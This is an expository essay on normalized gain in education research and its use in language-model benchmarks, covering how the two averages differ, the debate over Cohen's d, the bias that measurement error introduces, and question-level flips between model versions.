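In Hake's class of two, the covariance is 0.056 and the mean room is 0.625, which gives the difference of 0.09. The relation is exact for any set of scores if no baseline is perfect and the covariance divides by *N*. The average of gains is higher than the gain of averages when units with high baselines close a larger fraction of their room than units with low baselines, and lower when they close a smaller fraction. If all baselines are the same, the two are equal.

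Hake described this relation in words in a footnote to the 1998 survey. He added that the two averages usually agree within 5% in classes of more than 20, and took this as a sign that students' normalized gains hardly correlate with their baselines. But similar baselines can also keep the covariance small, even when the correlation is not. Zu (2026), in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, reports results for 135 trainee teachers on a 29-question test about electric circuits. Their mean score rose from 7.0 to 9.6 right answers. Zu's means, standard deviations and slope imply a correlation of about −0.4 between normalized gain and baseline, yet the two averages come to about 0.11 and 0.12. The baselines had a standard deviation of only 2.3 questions, while students could improve by 22 questions on average.

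Neither average shows how gain varies with baseline, so Zu ranks the students by baseline and plots normalized gain against rank. A straight line fitted to this plot puts the lowest-ranked students at almost twice the class's average gain and the highest-ranked close to zero, although measurement error in the baselines may account for part of the slope.

Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2014), in *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories*, advise teachers that the choice of average matters little in large classes. The relation above doesn't support this as a general rule, because it doesn't include the number of students. Chance affects the covariance less in a larger class, but the covariance won't approach zero if strong and weak students actually gain different shares of the points they could still gain.

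Readers often cannot tell which average a published figure is. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, says that the calculations in the literature can differ from Hake's by as much as 10%. It cites *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016), by Von Korff and colleagues, for the finding that most studies do not state which calculation they used. PhysPort's staff also found authors who printed the formula for the gain of averages but had calculated the average of gains.

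### Baselines near the maximum

The two averages can even have opposite signs. Suppose one student goes from 20 to 60 and another from 90 to 80. The first has a normalized gain of 40/80, or 0.5, and the second of −10/10, or −1, so the average of gains is −0.25. The class average rose from 55 to 70, so the gain of averages is 15/45, or 0.33. The second student had a ninth of the class's total room to improve, so that student's gain has a weight of one ninth in the gain of averages but one half in the average of gains.

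The normalized gain can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. A fall from 99 to 89 gives −10, and a perfect baseline gives a division by zero. Dellwo (2010) separates the change in a score into the share of wrong answers that become right and the share of right answers that become wrong. In these terms,

normalized gain = share corrected − share lost × x/(1 − x)

The factor x/(1 − x) is 1 at a baseline of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Losing 2% of the right answers therefore lowers a student's gain by 0.02, 0.18 or 1.98 at those baselines. Such losses are common, and some occur only because the student guessed right on the first test and wrong on the second.

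Language models have the same problem on benchmarks they have nearly mastered. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that scored 89.5% on 200 arithmetic questions before training and 90.5% after. If the two tests are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, three times the gain. Dividing the one-point gain by the 10.5 points the model could have gained gives a normalized gain of 0.095. That seems to mean training removed about a tenth of the remaining errors, but the standard error of the normalized gain is nearly 0.3. The maximum of 100% is at least known exactly, unlike a ceiling that has to be measured.

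In *FCI Gain Factor* (1999), Hake recommended calculating both averages and excluding students with perfect baseline scores from the average of gains. A group of physics teachers chose the gain of averages because it let them keep those students and because strong students whose scores drop slightly distort it less.

Marx and Cummings (2007) proposed a different measure, the normalized change. They divide a gain by the largest possible gain, as Hake does, but divide a loss by the largest possible loss, which is the baseline itself:

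normalized change = (y − x)/(1 − x) if the score rises, and (y − x)/x if it falls

The calculation excludes any student who scores 0% both times or 100% both times. All values now lie between −1 and 1. The student who fell from 90 to 80 gets −10/90, or −0.11, and the average for the two students becomes +0.19.

Normalized change solves the problem of extreme values but treats rises and falls unequally. If a student with a baseline of 90 is equally likely to score 95 or 85 on the second test, the expected raw gain and the expected normalized gain are both zero. The normalized change is either +0.5 or −0.06, so its expected value is +0.22, and a group of such students would seem to have improved. For a student who starts at 10 and is equally likely to move up or down by 5 points, the expected value is −0.22. The formula linking the two averages also no longer holds exactly once some students'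 scores fall.

### Bao's four cases

In *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, Bao (2006) asked whether the difference between the two averages could show how a class had changed. He considered four idealized patterns. In a constant shift, every student gains the same number of points. In an expansion, students who started high gain more points, and in a contraction they gain fewer but stay above the class average. In a reversal, which Bao calls an abnormal shift, students who started above the average finish below it and the others finish above it.

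A constant shift makes the average of gains larger than the gain of averages. If students who start at 20 and 60 both gain 20 points, the first gains a quarter of the points still available and the second gains half. Their average of gains is 0.375, while their gain of averages is 40/120, or 0.33. Expansion widens the difference because the second student, who has fewer points left to gain, also gains more points than the first. Bao proved that the average of gains is lower than the gain of averages in a reversal, but found that it could be higher or lower in a contraction.

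He then simulated 1,000 classes of 100 students for each of several versions of these patterns. The average baseline was 39%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, and the average gain was 20 points, so the gain of averages was always about 0.33. The table gives his results for seven versions and illustrates each with a class of two students, who start at 20 and 60. Their average always rises from 40 to 60. Losses are scored as normalized changes, as in Bao's paper.

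| Pattern | Spread after ÷ spread before | Student who started at 20 | Student who started at 60 | Average of gains for the two | Difference from the gain of averages in Bao's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 1.5 | 30 | 90 | 0.44 | +18.8% |
| Constant shift | 1.0 | 40 | 80 | 0.38 | +7.6% |
| Contraction | 0.9 | 42 | 78 | 0.36 | +5.2% |
| Contraction | 0.67 | 47 | 73 | 0.33 | 0.0% |
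| Contraction | 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 0.31 | −3.6% |
| Reversal | 0.5 | 70 | 50 | 0.23 | −14.9% |
| Reversal | 1.5 | 90 | 30 | 0.19 | −22.4% |

Bao inferred that when the average of gains is higher than the gain of averages, students with low baselines tend to have gained fewer points than the others, or about as many. When it is lower, they tend to have gained more.

The first half of this rule is too simple. In the contraction with a ratio of 0.9, the weaker students gained more points than the stronger ones, yet the average of gains was still 5.2% higher. Zu's paper supplies the exact dividing line for cases where the expected final score is a straight-line function of the baseline. Normalized gains are then unrelated to baselines when the slope of that line is

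(1 − mean of y)/(1 − mean of x)

For Bao's classes this is 0.41/0.61, or 0.67, which is where his simulation found no difference. The two measures agree there because when every student eliminates a third of their errors, the differences between students also shrink by a third. At a slope of 0.7, a student who started 15 points below the average would gain 24.5 points and one who started 15 points above it would gain 15.5, but the average of gains would still be slightly higher. The sign of the difference therefore indicates who closed the larger *share* of their room for improvement. The second half of Bao's rule is safer because, in a class that improved on average, a slope below the dividing line is also below 1, so the weaker students did gain more points.

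Bao also had real scores from 105 students in a physics course at Ohio State University. Their average of gains was 0.364 and their gain of averages was 0.435, so the first was 16% lower. He took this as a sign of some reversal, because quite a few students with medium or high baselines had gained nothing or lost points. The size of the difference fits his simulated reversals, but a strong contraction could also produce it if the baselines were more varied than in the simulation, and measurement error in the baselines also makes the difference more negative. The result is therefore better evidence that stronger students gained a smaller share of the points available to them than that students changed rank.

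### Benchmark subjects in place of students

The same arithmetic applies to a model tested on several subjects. Suppose training raises its score in accounting from 20% to 60% and lowers its score in geography from 90% to 80%, with 100 questions in each. The model made 90 errors before training and makes 60 after it. The gain of averages, +0.33, is the net reduction in errors as a share of the original errors. This measure suits a developer whose users will ask the same mix of questions as the benchmark.

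The average of gains instead measures the share of its errors that the model eliminated in the average subject, counting every subject equally. Errors halved in accounting but doubled in geography, so the gains are +0.5 and −1, and their average is −0.25. This average is useful for judging whether a training recipe helps across many fields, but one subject with a nearly perfect score before training can determine the result. If geography had fallen from 98% to 88%, also by 10 points, the average of gains would be −2.25, while the gain of averages would be +0.37.

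Subjects also have different numbers of questions. When the overall score pools all questions, each subject's weight in the gain of averages is the number of errors the model made in it before training. If the percentages for each subject stayed the same but there were 900 geography questions and 100 accounting questions, total errors would rise from 170 to 220, and the gain of averages would be −0.29 instead of +0.33. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 benchmarks in *The Flaw of Averages* and found that removing questions from overrepresented subjects changed overall scores substantially where models' performance was uneven across subjects.

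The choice matters less when all baselines are far from the maximum. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Hake's formula to measure how much models benefit from "skills", which are folders of instructions and code that a model can consult while working. There was no training, but the comparison has the same form. Across 18 combinations of model and software, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The average of gains was 25.5%, and the gain of averages, calculated from those two rates, is 25.1%. No combination started above 52%, and all of them improved. Both methods also give about 25% when applied across the benchmark's eight fields of work instead of the 18 combinations.

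*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a safety benchmark that uses the average of gains to measure harm. The benchmark tests whether fine-tuning makes a model misbehave in ways unrelated to the training examples. For each type of misbehaviour, it divides the increase in rate by the largest possible increase, then averages the results with equal weight. A small rise in a type that was already common before fine-tuning can therefore add a lot to the average. The paper also reports the raw increases, so readers can check how much the scaling matters.

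Dividing by the baseline instead of the room for improvement causes the opposite problem, because low baselines then have the most influence. A rise from 2% to 4% is a relative gain of 100%, while a rise from 80% to 84% is a relative gain of 5%. These gains average 52.5%, but the combined score rises by only 7%. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports a 36.1% improvement calculated this way over 19 model-benchmark pairs, and warns that pairs with small baselines can contribute large relative changes.

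When the units are single questions marked right or wrong, the average of gains cannot be computed. A question the model answered correctly before training has no room to improve, so its normalized gain is undefined. Leaving those questions out gives the share of wrong answers that became right. This share is never negative, and it omits every question the model got right before training and wrong afterward.

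## The dispute over whether normalized gain favours well-prepared students

Hake trusted the normalized gain partly because it was almost unrelated to the baseline in his survey. Coletta and Phillips (2005), in *Interpreting FCI scores*, later examined 38 classes with 2,948 students and found that classes with higher baselines tended to have higher normalized gains, with a correlation of 0.33. Von Korff and colleagues pooled the results of about 50,000 students and found no correlation. PhysPort describes the evidence as mixed.

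A positive correlation between starting scores and normalized gain could mean that the formula inflates the gains of classes that start high, or that well-prepared students really learn more. Physics teachers have argued about this since 2018, and measurement error became part of the argument later.

### The case for Cohen's d

Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, think the formula is at fault. They recommend Cohen's d, the usual measure of change in psychology and most educational research, which divides the raw gain by the spread of the scores:

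d = (mean after − mean before)/s

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation, the square root of the average of the two variances. If a class's mean score rises from 40 to 60 and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 20, *d* is 1 and the normalized gain is 0.33.

Their data came from 4,551 students in 89 courses at 17 American institutions. Each student took one of nine tests in physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics. They calculated each course's normalized gain from its average scores, as Hake did. The table compares how each measure correlated with the baseline in the two surveys.

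| Measure | Hake, 62 courses | Nissen and colleagues, 89 courses |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | +0.55 | +0.81 |
| Raw gain | −0.49 | +0.11 |
| Normalized gain | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Cohen's d | not reported | −0.11 |

The results disagree because the raw gains differed. In Hake's data, classes with high baselines gained fewer points than the others, roughly in proportion to their smaller room for improvement, so their normalized gains were about the same. In the later survey, high-baseline classes gained about as many points as the others, so dividing by their smaller room for improvement made their normalized gains higher.

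Whether normalized gain is biased towards well-prepared students depends on what counts as equal learning. Suppose two classes start at 30 and 60 out of 100, with standard deviations of 20, and both gain 20 points. Their normalized gains are 0.29 and 0.5, while *d* is 1 for both. If instead both classes eliminate half their errors, one goes from 30 to 65 and the other from 60 to 80. Both normalized gains are then 0.5, but *d* is 1.75 for the first class and 1 for the second. When classes have the same spread, *d* is proportional to the raw gain, so it favours classes with low baselines if learning removes the same share of errors in every class.

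Nissen and colleagues also fitted a regression in which *d* alone explained 56% of the variance in normalized gain. Adding the mean and standard deviation of the baselines raised this to 92%, which they took as further evidence of bias. But with scores written as shares of the maximum, the definitions already imply

normalized gain = d × s/(1 − mean baseline)

so the baseline and the spread must account for most of what *d* leaves unexplained, whichever measure is better. The regression can't tell us which one to trust.

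Their comparison of men and women better shows the practical consequences. Men had the higher baseline in 41 of 43 courses and the larger normalized gain in 33, but the larger *d* in only 22. Nissen and colleagues call a course equitable if the group that starts lower improves at least as much as the other. By that definition, 10 courses were equitable when improvement was measured by normalized gain and 21 when it was measured by *d*.

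They also cite Willoughby and Metz, who found in 2009 that men learned more than women according to the normalized gain, but not according to other measures of gain, course grades or individual exams. Grades and exams are useful here because they don't depend on either formula. The choice of measure can also hide a gap. One group concluded from normalized gains and average scores that highly interactive teaching had eliminated the gap between men and women, but a later analysis using effect sizes such as *d* found that some of it remained.

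Cohen's *d* has its own weakness, because the spread of scores depends on who enrols. A class of similar students gets a higher *d* than a mixed class for the same gain in points. Measurement error also widens the spread, which lowers *d*. If both tests have a reliability of 0.7, a class whose *d* would be 1 without error has a *d* of √0.7, or about 0.84.

### Reasoning ability as a missing variable

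Coletta and Steinert replied in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used* (2020) that the correlation comes from omitted variable bias, which occurs when an analysis leaves out something that influences both of the quantities it compares. Students who reason well tend to know more mechanics at the start and to learn more from the course, so baselines and gains will be correlated even if the baseline itself has no effect on the gain. Coletta and Steinert present five examples, including one that Nissen and colleagues had cited, in which they find no bias after a more careful analysis.

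There is good evidence that ability matters. *Interpreting force concept inventory scores* (Coletta, Phillips and Steinert, 2007) compared students' normalized gains with their scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. The correlation was 0.57 for 335 students at a high school and 0.46 for 292 at a university, all in interactive courses.

If the baseline were related to the gain only through ability, the correlation between baseline and gain would be the product of their correlations with ability. The correlations with SAT scores are 0.57 for the gain and 0.58 for the baseline, and their product is 0.33, as large as the correlation Coletta and Phillips found. The comparison is rough, because their figure comes from class averages and the SAT figures come from individual students, but it shows that ability could produce the whole correlation.

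Coletta and Steinert's reply supports the formula better than it supports comparisons between classes. They advise readers to consider a class's SAT scores, or its scores on Lawson's test of scientific reasoning, alongside its normalized gain. They think students' abilities may affect the gain more than the teaching does. Both sides therefore expect a teacher with weaker students to get a lower normalized gain for equally good teaching. Anyone judging the teaching has to correct for this difference, whether it is a bias in the measure, as Nissen and colleagues say, or a real difference in learning, as Coletta and Steinert say.

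Switching to *d* doesn't make that correction. Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond normalized gain*, followed 4,409 students in one university's mechanics course over 17 semesters. Spring classes were better prepared than autumn ones, probably because students ready for calculus in their first autumn could take physics the following spring. Spring classes also had higher baselines, mathematics admission test scores, normalized gains and values of *d*.

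Christman and colleagues recommend plotting students' final scores against their baselines and using the curve to predict how a class with different baselines would do. Measurement error affects this method too. The average baseline in their course was 23%. If the reliability is 0.7, a student there with a baseline score of 60% has an expected true score of 23 + 0.7 × 37, or 49%. In a class that averages 60%, a student with the same score has an expected true score of 60%. A curve from the weaker class will therefore tend to underestimate the stronger class's final scores.

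### A model in which the baseline makes no difference

Class averages contain little measurement error, so neither side had needed to say much about it. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, turned to individual students, whose scores contain a lot. In their model, a student's true scores before and after the course, *x* and *y*, are related by

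y = x + (1 − x)g

where *g* is the student's learning rate, the share of the unknown material that the student learns. With a rate of 0.4, someone who starts at 60% learns four tenths of the remaining 40% and finishes at 76%. Rates can differ between students, but the model assumes that they are unrelated to baselines. Nissen and colleagues would dispute this assumption, since they point out that earlier achievement is one of the best predictors of later achievement.

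If the tests contain no error, each student's normalized gain equals that student's learning rate, so the average of gains equals the average rate. The gain of averages gives more weight to students with more room to improve. Because room to improve and learning rate are unrelated, this weighting makes no difference in a large class, and both methods give the average rate.

Measurement error makes the average of students' gains differ from the gain calculated from class averages. Suppose many students have a true baseline of 60% and a learning rate of 0.4, so their true final score is 76%. On the first test, half of them score 10 points too high and half 10 points too low. The first half seem to go from 70 to 76, a normalized gain of 6/30, or 0.2. The other half seem to go from 50 to 76, a gain of 26/50, or 0.52. The average of these gains is 0.36. The class averages are still 60 and 76 because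 the errors cancel, so the gain calculated from them is 0.4, the true value.

The errors in the two halves don't cancel because luck changes the denominator as well as the numerator. The lucky students' measured gain is 0.2 too low, while the unlucky students' is only 0.12 too high. Testing more students makes the average of gains more precise, but it will still approach 0.36.

In the simulations by Navarrete and colleagues, learning rates were unrelated to baselines, but a correlation between observed baselines and individual gains appeared when the scores contained error. The correlation is negative, since the students who were lucky on the first test look like slow learners. If true scores rise in a straight line with observed ones, the expected gain of students with an observed baseline *X* is

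mean rate − (1 − mean rate)(1 − r)(X − mean baseline)/(1 − X)

where *r* is the reliability. The table works this out for a class with a mean baseline of 40%, a learning rate of 0.4 for everyone and a reliability of 0.7.

| Observed baseline | Expected normalized gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.04 |

Students who scored 80% would seem to have learned almost nothing, although they learned the same share of the remaining material as everyone else.

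Nissen and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which high baselines went with high gains. They also used class averages, in which the errors mostly cancel. If each student's score has an error of 10 points, the average of 50 students has an error of only 1.4 points. Noise therefore can't explain their correlation of +0.43, and may have slightly weakened it. Navarrete and colleagues' result is a good reason to prefer the gain of averages to the average of gains, but it doesn't refute the claim that the gain of averages favours well-prepared classes.

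### Checking the proof

Navarrete and colleagues are right that error makes the average of gains too low, but one step in their proof seems to be wrong. In Equation 23, they appear to treat a student's two observed scores, *X* before the course and *Y* after it, as independent once the learning rate is fixed. In that case, the mean of (1 − Y)/(1 − X) would equal the mean of 1 − Y multiplied by the mean of 1/(1 − X). But the scores are not independent, because students who knew more before the course also know more after it, even if they all learn at the same rate.

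If two students measured without error start at 20% and 60% and both have a learning rate of 0.4, they finish at 52% and 76%. Each has a normalized gain of 0.4, so the average gain is 0.4. If we assume independence, we instead multiply the mean of 0.48 and 0.24, which is 0.36, by the mean of 1/0.8 and 1/0.4, which is 1.875. The product is 0.675, which gives an average gain of 1 − 0.675, or 0.325. The independence assumption therefore implies a large bias even with perfect measurements, which contradicts the paper's own result for scores without error.

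A direct calculation avoids the assumption. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the two scores, independent of each other and of everything else, with an average of zero. A student's observed gain is

1 − (1 − Y)/(1 − X) = 1 − [(1 − x)(1 − g) − e₂]/(1 − x − e₁)

On average e₂ drops out. Dividing top and bottom by 1 − x leaves

average of gains = 1 − (1 − mean rate) × mean of 1/(1 − t)

where t = e₁/(1 − x), the baseline error as a share of the student's room to improve. For small errors, 1/(1 − t) is close to 1 + t + t². The average of *t* is zero, but *t²* is never negative, so

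bias ≈ −(1 − mean rate) × error variance × mean of 1/(1 − x)²

The bias is negative whenever the mean rate is below 1, as Navarrete and colleagues concluded, and zero when there is no error. For a true baseline of 0.6, a rate of 0.4 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bias is −0.6 × 0.01/0.16, or about −0.04. This agrees with the class whose average of gains fell from 0.4 to 0.36.

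The bias can be tiny even when the correlation is easy to see. With the settings of their main simulation and a reliability of 0.7, the same kind of approximation gives a bias of about −0.004 and a correlation of about −0.26 between observed baseline and individual gain. In this case, a teacher could safely report the average of the students' gains, but a plot of those gains against the students' baselines would be misleading.

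The bias grows quickly near the maximum score. If the true baseline is 0.8 instead of 0.6 and the error stays the same, the formula gives a bias of −0.15. If half the students score 10 points too high and half score 10 points too low, the exact bias is −0.2. The two figures differ because the formula is an approximation that gets worse as the error approaches the gap between the baseline and the maximum. Errors also can't stay symmetrical near the top of a real test, since nobody can score above 100%.

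Researchers also disagree about whether normalized gains have a meaningful average. Burkholder and colleagues argued that the gains of whole classes approximately follow a Cauchy distribution. Extreme values are so common in this distribution that its mean and standard deviation don't exist, which would rule out the usual comparisons between classes. *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains* (Coletta, 2023) responds to their argument. Ratios can behave this way when the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. The risk seems small for class averages, since the highest baseline in Hake's survey was 71%, but individual students do score close to 100%.

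So do language models on individual subjects of a benchmark. For a subject with *n* questions, the binomial error variance is x(1 − x)/n, and the bias in that subject's normalized gain becomes

bias ≈ −(1 − g) × x/(n(1 − x))

Suppose training cuts a model's true error rate by 30% in every subject. In a subject with 100 questions and a true baseline of 90%, the expected normalized gain is about 0.24 instead of 0.30. At a baseline of 50%, it is 0.29. These figures apply if each test uses newly drawn questions. If both tests use the same questions, the only measurement error comes from randomness in the model's answers, so the bias is smaller.

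### Separating noise from real differences

The difference between the two averages depends on the covariance between baseline and normalized gain, which can arise without any noise. When every student gains the same number of points, as in Bao's constant shift, students with high baselines gain a larger share of the points still available to them. This makes the correlation positive, whereas noise lowers it.

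The two effects can cancel. In the earlier example, where two students start at 20 and 60 and both gain 20 points, the average of gains is 0.375 and the gain of averages is 0.33. If each baseline is equally likely to be about 13 points too high or too low, the expected average of gains also falls to 0.33. A teacher with a large class of such students would find that the two averages agree and could conclude that the baseline made no difference, even though the stronger students gained twice the share of their available points that the weaker students did. An average of gains below the gain of averages is just as ambiguous, because either noise or smaller true gains among strong students could cause it.

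Other information about the students can help. In *What can normalized gain reveal about individual learning on the FCI?*, Pawl found that the class's average normalized gain described students above a certain baseline reasonably well, but not those below it. Students who showed certain key misconceptions on the first test tended to have lower gains. Such students usually have low baselines, and noise would have made their gains look higher, so noise is unlikely to explain the lower gains. SAT scores have a similar advantage, because luck on the SAT is unrelated to luck on the physics test.

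The most direct solution is to measure a second baseline, as was suggested for blood pressure. The teacher groups the students by their first baseline, then calculates each group's gain of averages from the second baseline and the final score. In the class where everyone's true baseline is 60%, the students who first scored 70% will average 60% on the second baseline, and so will those who first scored 50%. Both groups finish at 76%, so both have a normalized gain of 0.4 instead of 0.2 and 0.52. Any difference between large groups then reflects real learning, provided the errors in the two baselines are independent. Students may violate this condition by remembering their earlier guesses, but a language model has no memory of an earlier run unless its developers give it one.

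Repeated baselines would also help interpret Zu's profiles of normalized gain by baseline rank. Zu averages the gains of students with the same baseline, and warns that this reduces random fluctuations but may leave systematic errors linked to the baseline. Students with the highest baseline scores were luckier on average than the rest, and averaging their gains doesn't remove the effect of that luck.

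Resampling doesn't remove the effect of luck in baseline scores either. Zu repeatedly resampled the 135 trainee teachers and found that gains fell as baseline scores rose in all three comparisons, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. But each resampled student keeps the same lucky or unlucky baseline score, so the intervals show that the pattern is unlikely to come from the choice of students, but not that it comes from learning.

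Zu's figures allow a better test. Under the model of Navarrete and colleagues, a line fitted to final scores against observed baselines has the slope

slope = reliability × (1 − mean after)/(1 − mean before)

The fraction is the slope at which normalized gain would be unrelated to baseline. Dividing the observed slope by this fraction gives the reliability the first test would need for noise alone to explain the pattern. The trainee teachers answered the 29 questions about electric circuits individually and then immediately again while discussing them in groups, both before and after seven weeks of teaching.

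| Comparison | Observed slope | Slope if gain were unrelated to baseline | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone to group, before teaching | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Alone to group, after teaching | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Alone before teaching to alone after it | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

These reliabilities are low but consistent with each other. Two of the comparisons start from the same individual test before teaching, and they require almost the same reliability, 0.35 and 0.33. The comparison that starts after teaching requires a higher one, which fits the wider spread of individual scores by then, with a standard deviation of 2.99 questions instead of 2.27. An error variance of 3.4 on both occasions would give reliabilities of 0.34 and 0.62.

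A reliability this low before teaching is also plausible. The students averaged 7.0 right answers. If every student had had a 24% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of 2.3, about as large as the one observed. Noise may therefore account for most, and possibly all, of the decline in Zu's profiles.

The calculation assumes independent errors, but students who had just guessed an answer may have repeated it in their group, so the agreement isn't proof. A second individual test, given some days after the first but before teaching, would show how reliable the baselines were.

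## Model updates and post-training: which questions are gained and lost

When each question is marked right or wrong, the raw gain is the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. A gain of 2 points on 1,000 questions could come from 20 new right answers and no losses, or from 170 new right answers and 150 losses. Anyone who relied on the 150 lost answers would be worse off after an update of the second kind. Some answers also flip by chance, so we can't tell which questions an update affected without knowing how many would have flipped anyway.

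### Flips caused by a new seed

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, counted *negative flips*, the cases an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Replacing it with a larger version raised accuracy on one task by only 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the answers went from right to wrong, so another 3.17% must have gone from wrong to right.

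They also retrained the same model with a different seed. On the four tasks they tabulate first, accuracy changed by less than a point, but 2.3% to 4.2% of answers were negative flips. On another task, with only about 300 examples, 11.4% were. These classifiers always pick their most probable answer, so the flips come from differences between the trained copies, not from random sampling of answers. When five retrained copies voted on each answer, the average negative flip rate over seven tasks fell from 4.3% to 1.9%, as we would expect if many flips came from chance differences between training runs. Negative flips after an update are therefore weak evidence against the new training recipe, because repeating the old recipe would also have produced some.

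Published rates of right-to-wrong flips can have different denominators. Xie and colleagues divide by all test cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the cases the old model got right. If the old model scored 40% and 4% of all its answers went from right to wrong, the rate is 4% by the first definition and 10% by the second. The 2026 paper takes one answer per question at temperature zero to make the flips reproducible, but a reproducible flip can still come from a trivial change in the model. On a question with two options, an update that lowers the probability of the right one from 51% to 49% flips the answer every time.

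### Ten attempts at each question

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) instead had each model answer every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, and were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli compared two pairs of small models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5.

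To decide which questions had changed, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax proposed in 1991 for judging whether a patient in psychotherapy has improved by more than measurement error could explain. For a benchmark question it is

index = (share right after − share right before)/S

where *S* is the standard error of the difference. Each version's own standard error is SD × √(1 − r), with SD the standard deviation of the 2,000 observed shares and *r* their reliability. *S* is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. An index above 1.96 counts as reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as reliable deterioration.

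The reliabilities were between 0.966 and 0.996, so *S* is small, at 0.085 for the Llama pair and 0.055 for the Qwen pair. Multiplying *S* by 1.96 gives minimum changes of 0.167 and 0.107. Shares out of ten move in steps of 0.1, so a change of two answers out of ten is enough to meet the minimum in both pairs.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
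| Improved, of all 2,000 questions | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Worsened, of all 2,000 questions | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Improved, of those left | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Worsened, of those left | 28.4% | 39.0% |

The excluded questions are those that both versions of a model always got wrong or both always got right. For Qwen, the two sets of percentages give the same 560 changed questions. For Llama they conflict, because 62.1% of 952 is 591 questions and 21.3% of 2,000 is only 426. The smaller count would fit a cut-off of three answers instead of two, as would the average sizes of change that Cacioli reports.

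Whether accuracy on a question rose or fell depended strongly on how often the old version had answered it correctly. Of the Llama questions that the old version had answered correctly at most twice in ten attempts, 163 improved and none worsened. Of those it had answered correctly at least eight times, 105 worsened and none improved. Qwen showed nearly the same pattern. Cacioli attributes this pattern to regression towards the middle of the scale, but two steps in the analysis also contributed.

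### Questions that could only move one way

The exclusions depend on the second test. A question that began at 0 stays in the analysis only if the new version got it right at least once, so every such question that remains had to improve. Likewise, every remaining question that began at 10 out of 10 had to get worse.

Such questions make up a large part of the sample. Llama 3 always failed 906 questions and always solved 524. Cacioli excluded 1,048 of these 1,430, which leaves 382 that began at one end of the scale and had to move away from it. They make up 40% of the 952 questions analyzed. For Qwen, the same subtraction gives 368 of 652, or 56%.

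A question can fall in this group by luck alone. Suppose 100 questions have a true solve rate of 0.1 in both versions. About 35 of them will get no right answers in the first ten attempts. About 12 of those 35 will again get none in the second ten, and the analysis excludes them. The other 23 stay and appear to have improved, 9 of them by at least the two right answers needed for a reliable change. So luck alone makes 26% of the questions that began at 0 count as reliably improved before the exclusions, and 40% after them.

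The cut-off also limits which questions can count as worse. If it was two, a question that starts with zero or one right answers cannot count as worse, and a question that starts with two can do so only by falling to zero. If it was three, no question in the lowest group could have counted as worse. We can therefore learn little about the update from the counts of 163 improved and none worsened.

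Cacioli's data would allow a fairer test. Five of the old version's ten attempts could be used to sort the questions by baseline and the other five to measure the change, so that chance errors in the baseline would not also affect the measured change. Dropping the exclusions would also restore the questions whose scores did not change.

### One error estimate for every question

Luck affects some questions more than others. If the model's true solve rate on a question is *p*, the share solved in ten attempts has variance p(1 − p)/10. This is zero for a question that the model always or never solves, and largest at p = 0.5. At that rate, the difference between two sets of ten attempts has a standard error of 0.22, so the number of correct answers would have to change by at least five to reach 1.96 standard errors. But *S* is an average over all 2,000 questions, and the many whose results never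 vary lower it to 0.085.

If a question has a true solve rate of 0.5 in both versions, two sets of ten attempts have a 50% chance of differing by at least two correct answers. The index would therefore flag half of such questions as reliably changed, although its threshold is meant to allow only 5% false flags. At a solve rate of 0.9, the chance is 24%. Even a cut-off of three answers would wrongly flag 26% of questions with a solve rate of 0.5.

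The high reliability doesn't protect against this, because it comes mostly from the gap between questions a model always solves and those it never solves.

One of Cacioli's two checks is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "old version" and "new version" 1,000 times to see what counts could arise by chance. For Llama, 321 questions improved and 270 worsened, and both counts exceed 229, the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. For Qwen, the 95th percentile is 299, which the 306 improvements exceed but the 254 deteriorations don't. Cacioli concludes that improvements exceeded chance in both pairs of versions.

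However, the percentiles suggest that the shuffling kept each question's ten attempts together. Swapping two whole sets of ten turns a gain of three correct answers into a loss of three. The number of changed Qwen questions would then always be 560, and the shuffling would decide only the direction of each change, like a coin toss. In 560 tosses, the average number of heads is 280 and the 95th percentile is about 299, the figure Cacioli reports. Such a test can show that gains outnumber losses by more than chance would allow, but not that the changes are larger than chance would produce.

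The coin-toss test also cannot show an excess of both improvements and deteriorations, because the two counts add up to a fixed total. The Llama result seems to show both because its threshold, 229, is about the 95th percentile for 426 tosses, while the improvements and deteriorations add up to 591. For 591 tosses the 95th percentile would be about 315, which the improvements would barely exceed and the deteriorations would not. A more suitable test would pool the 20 attempts at each question and split them at random into two sets of ten, to show how much two sets differ when the solve rate is the same.

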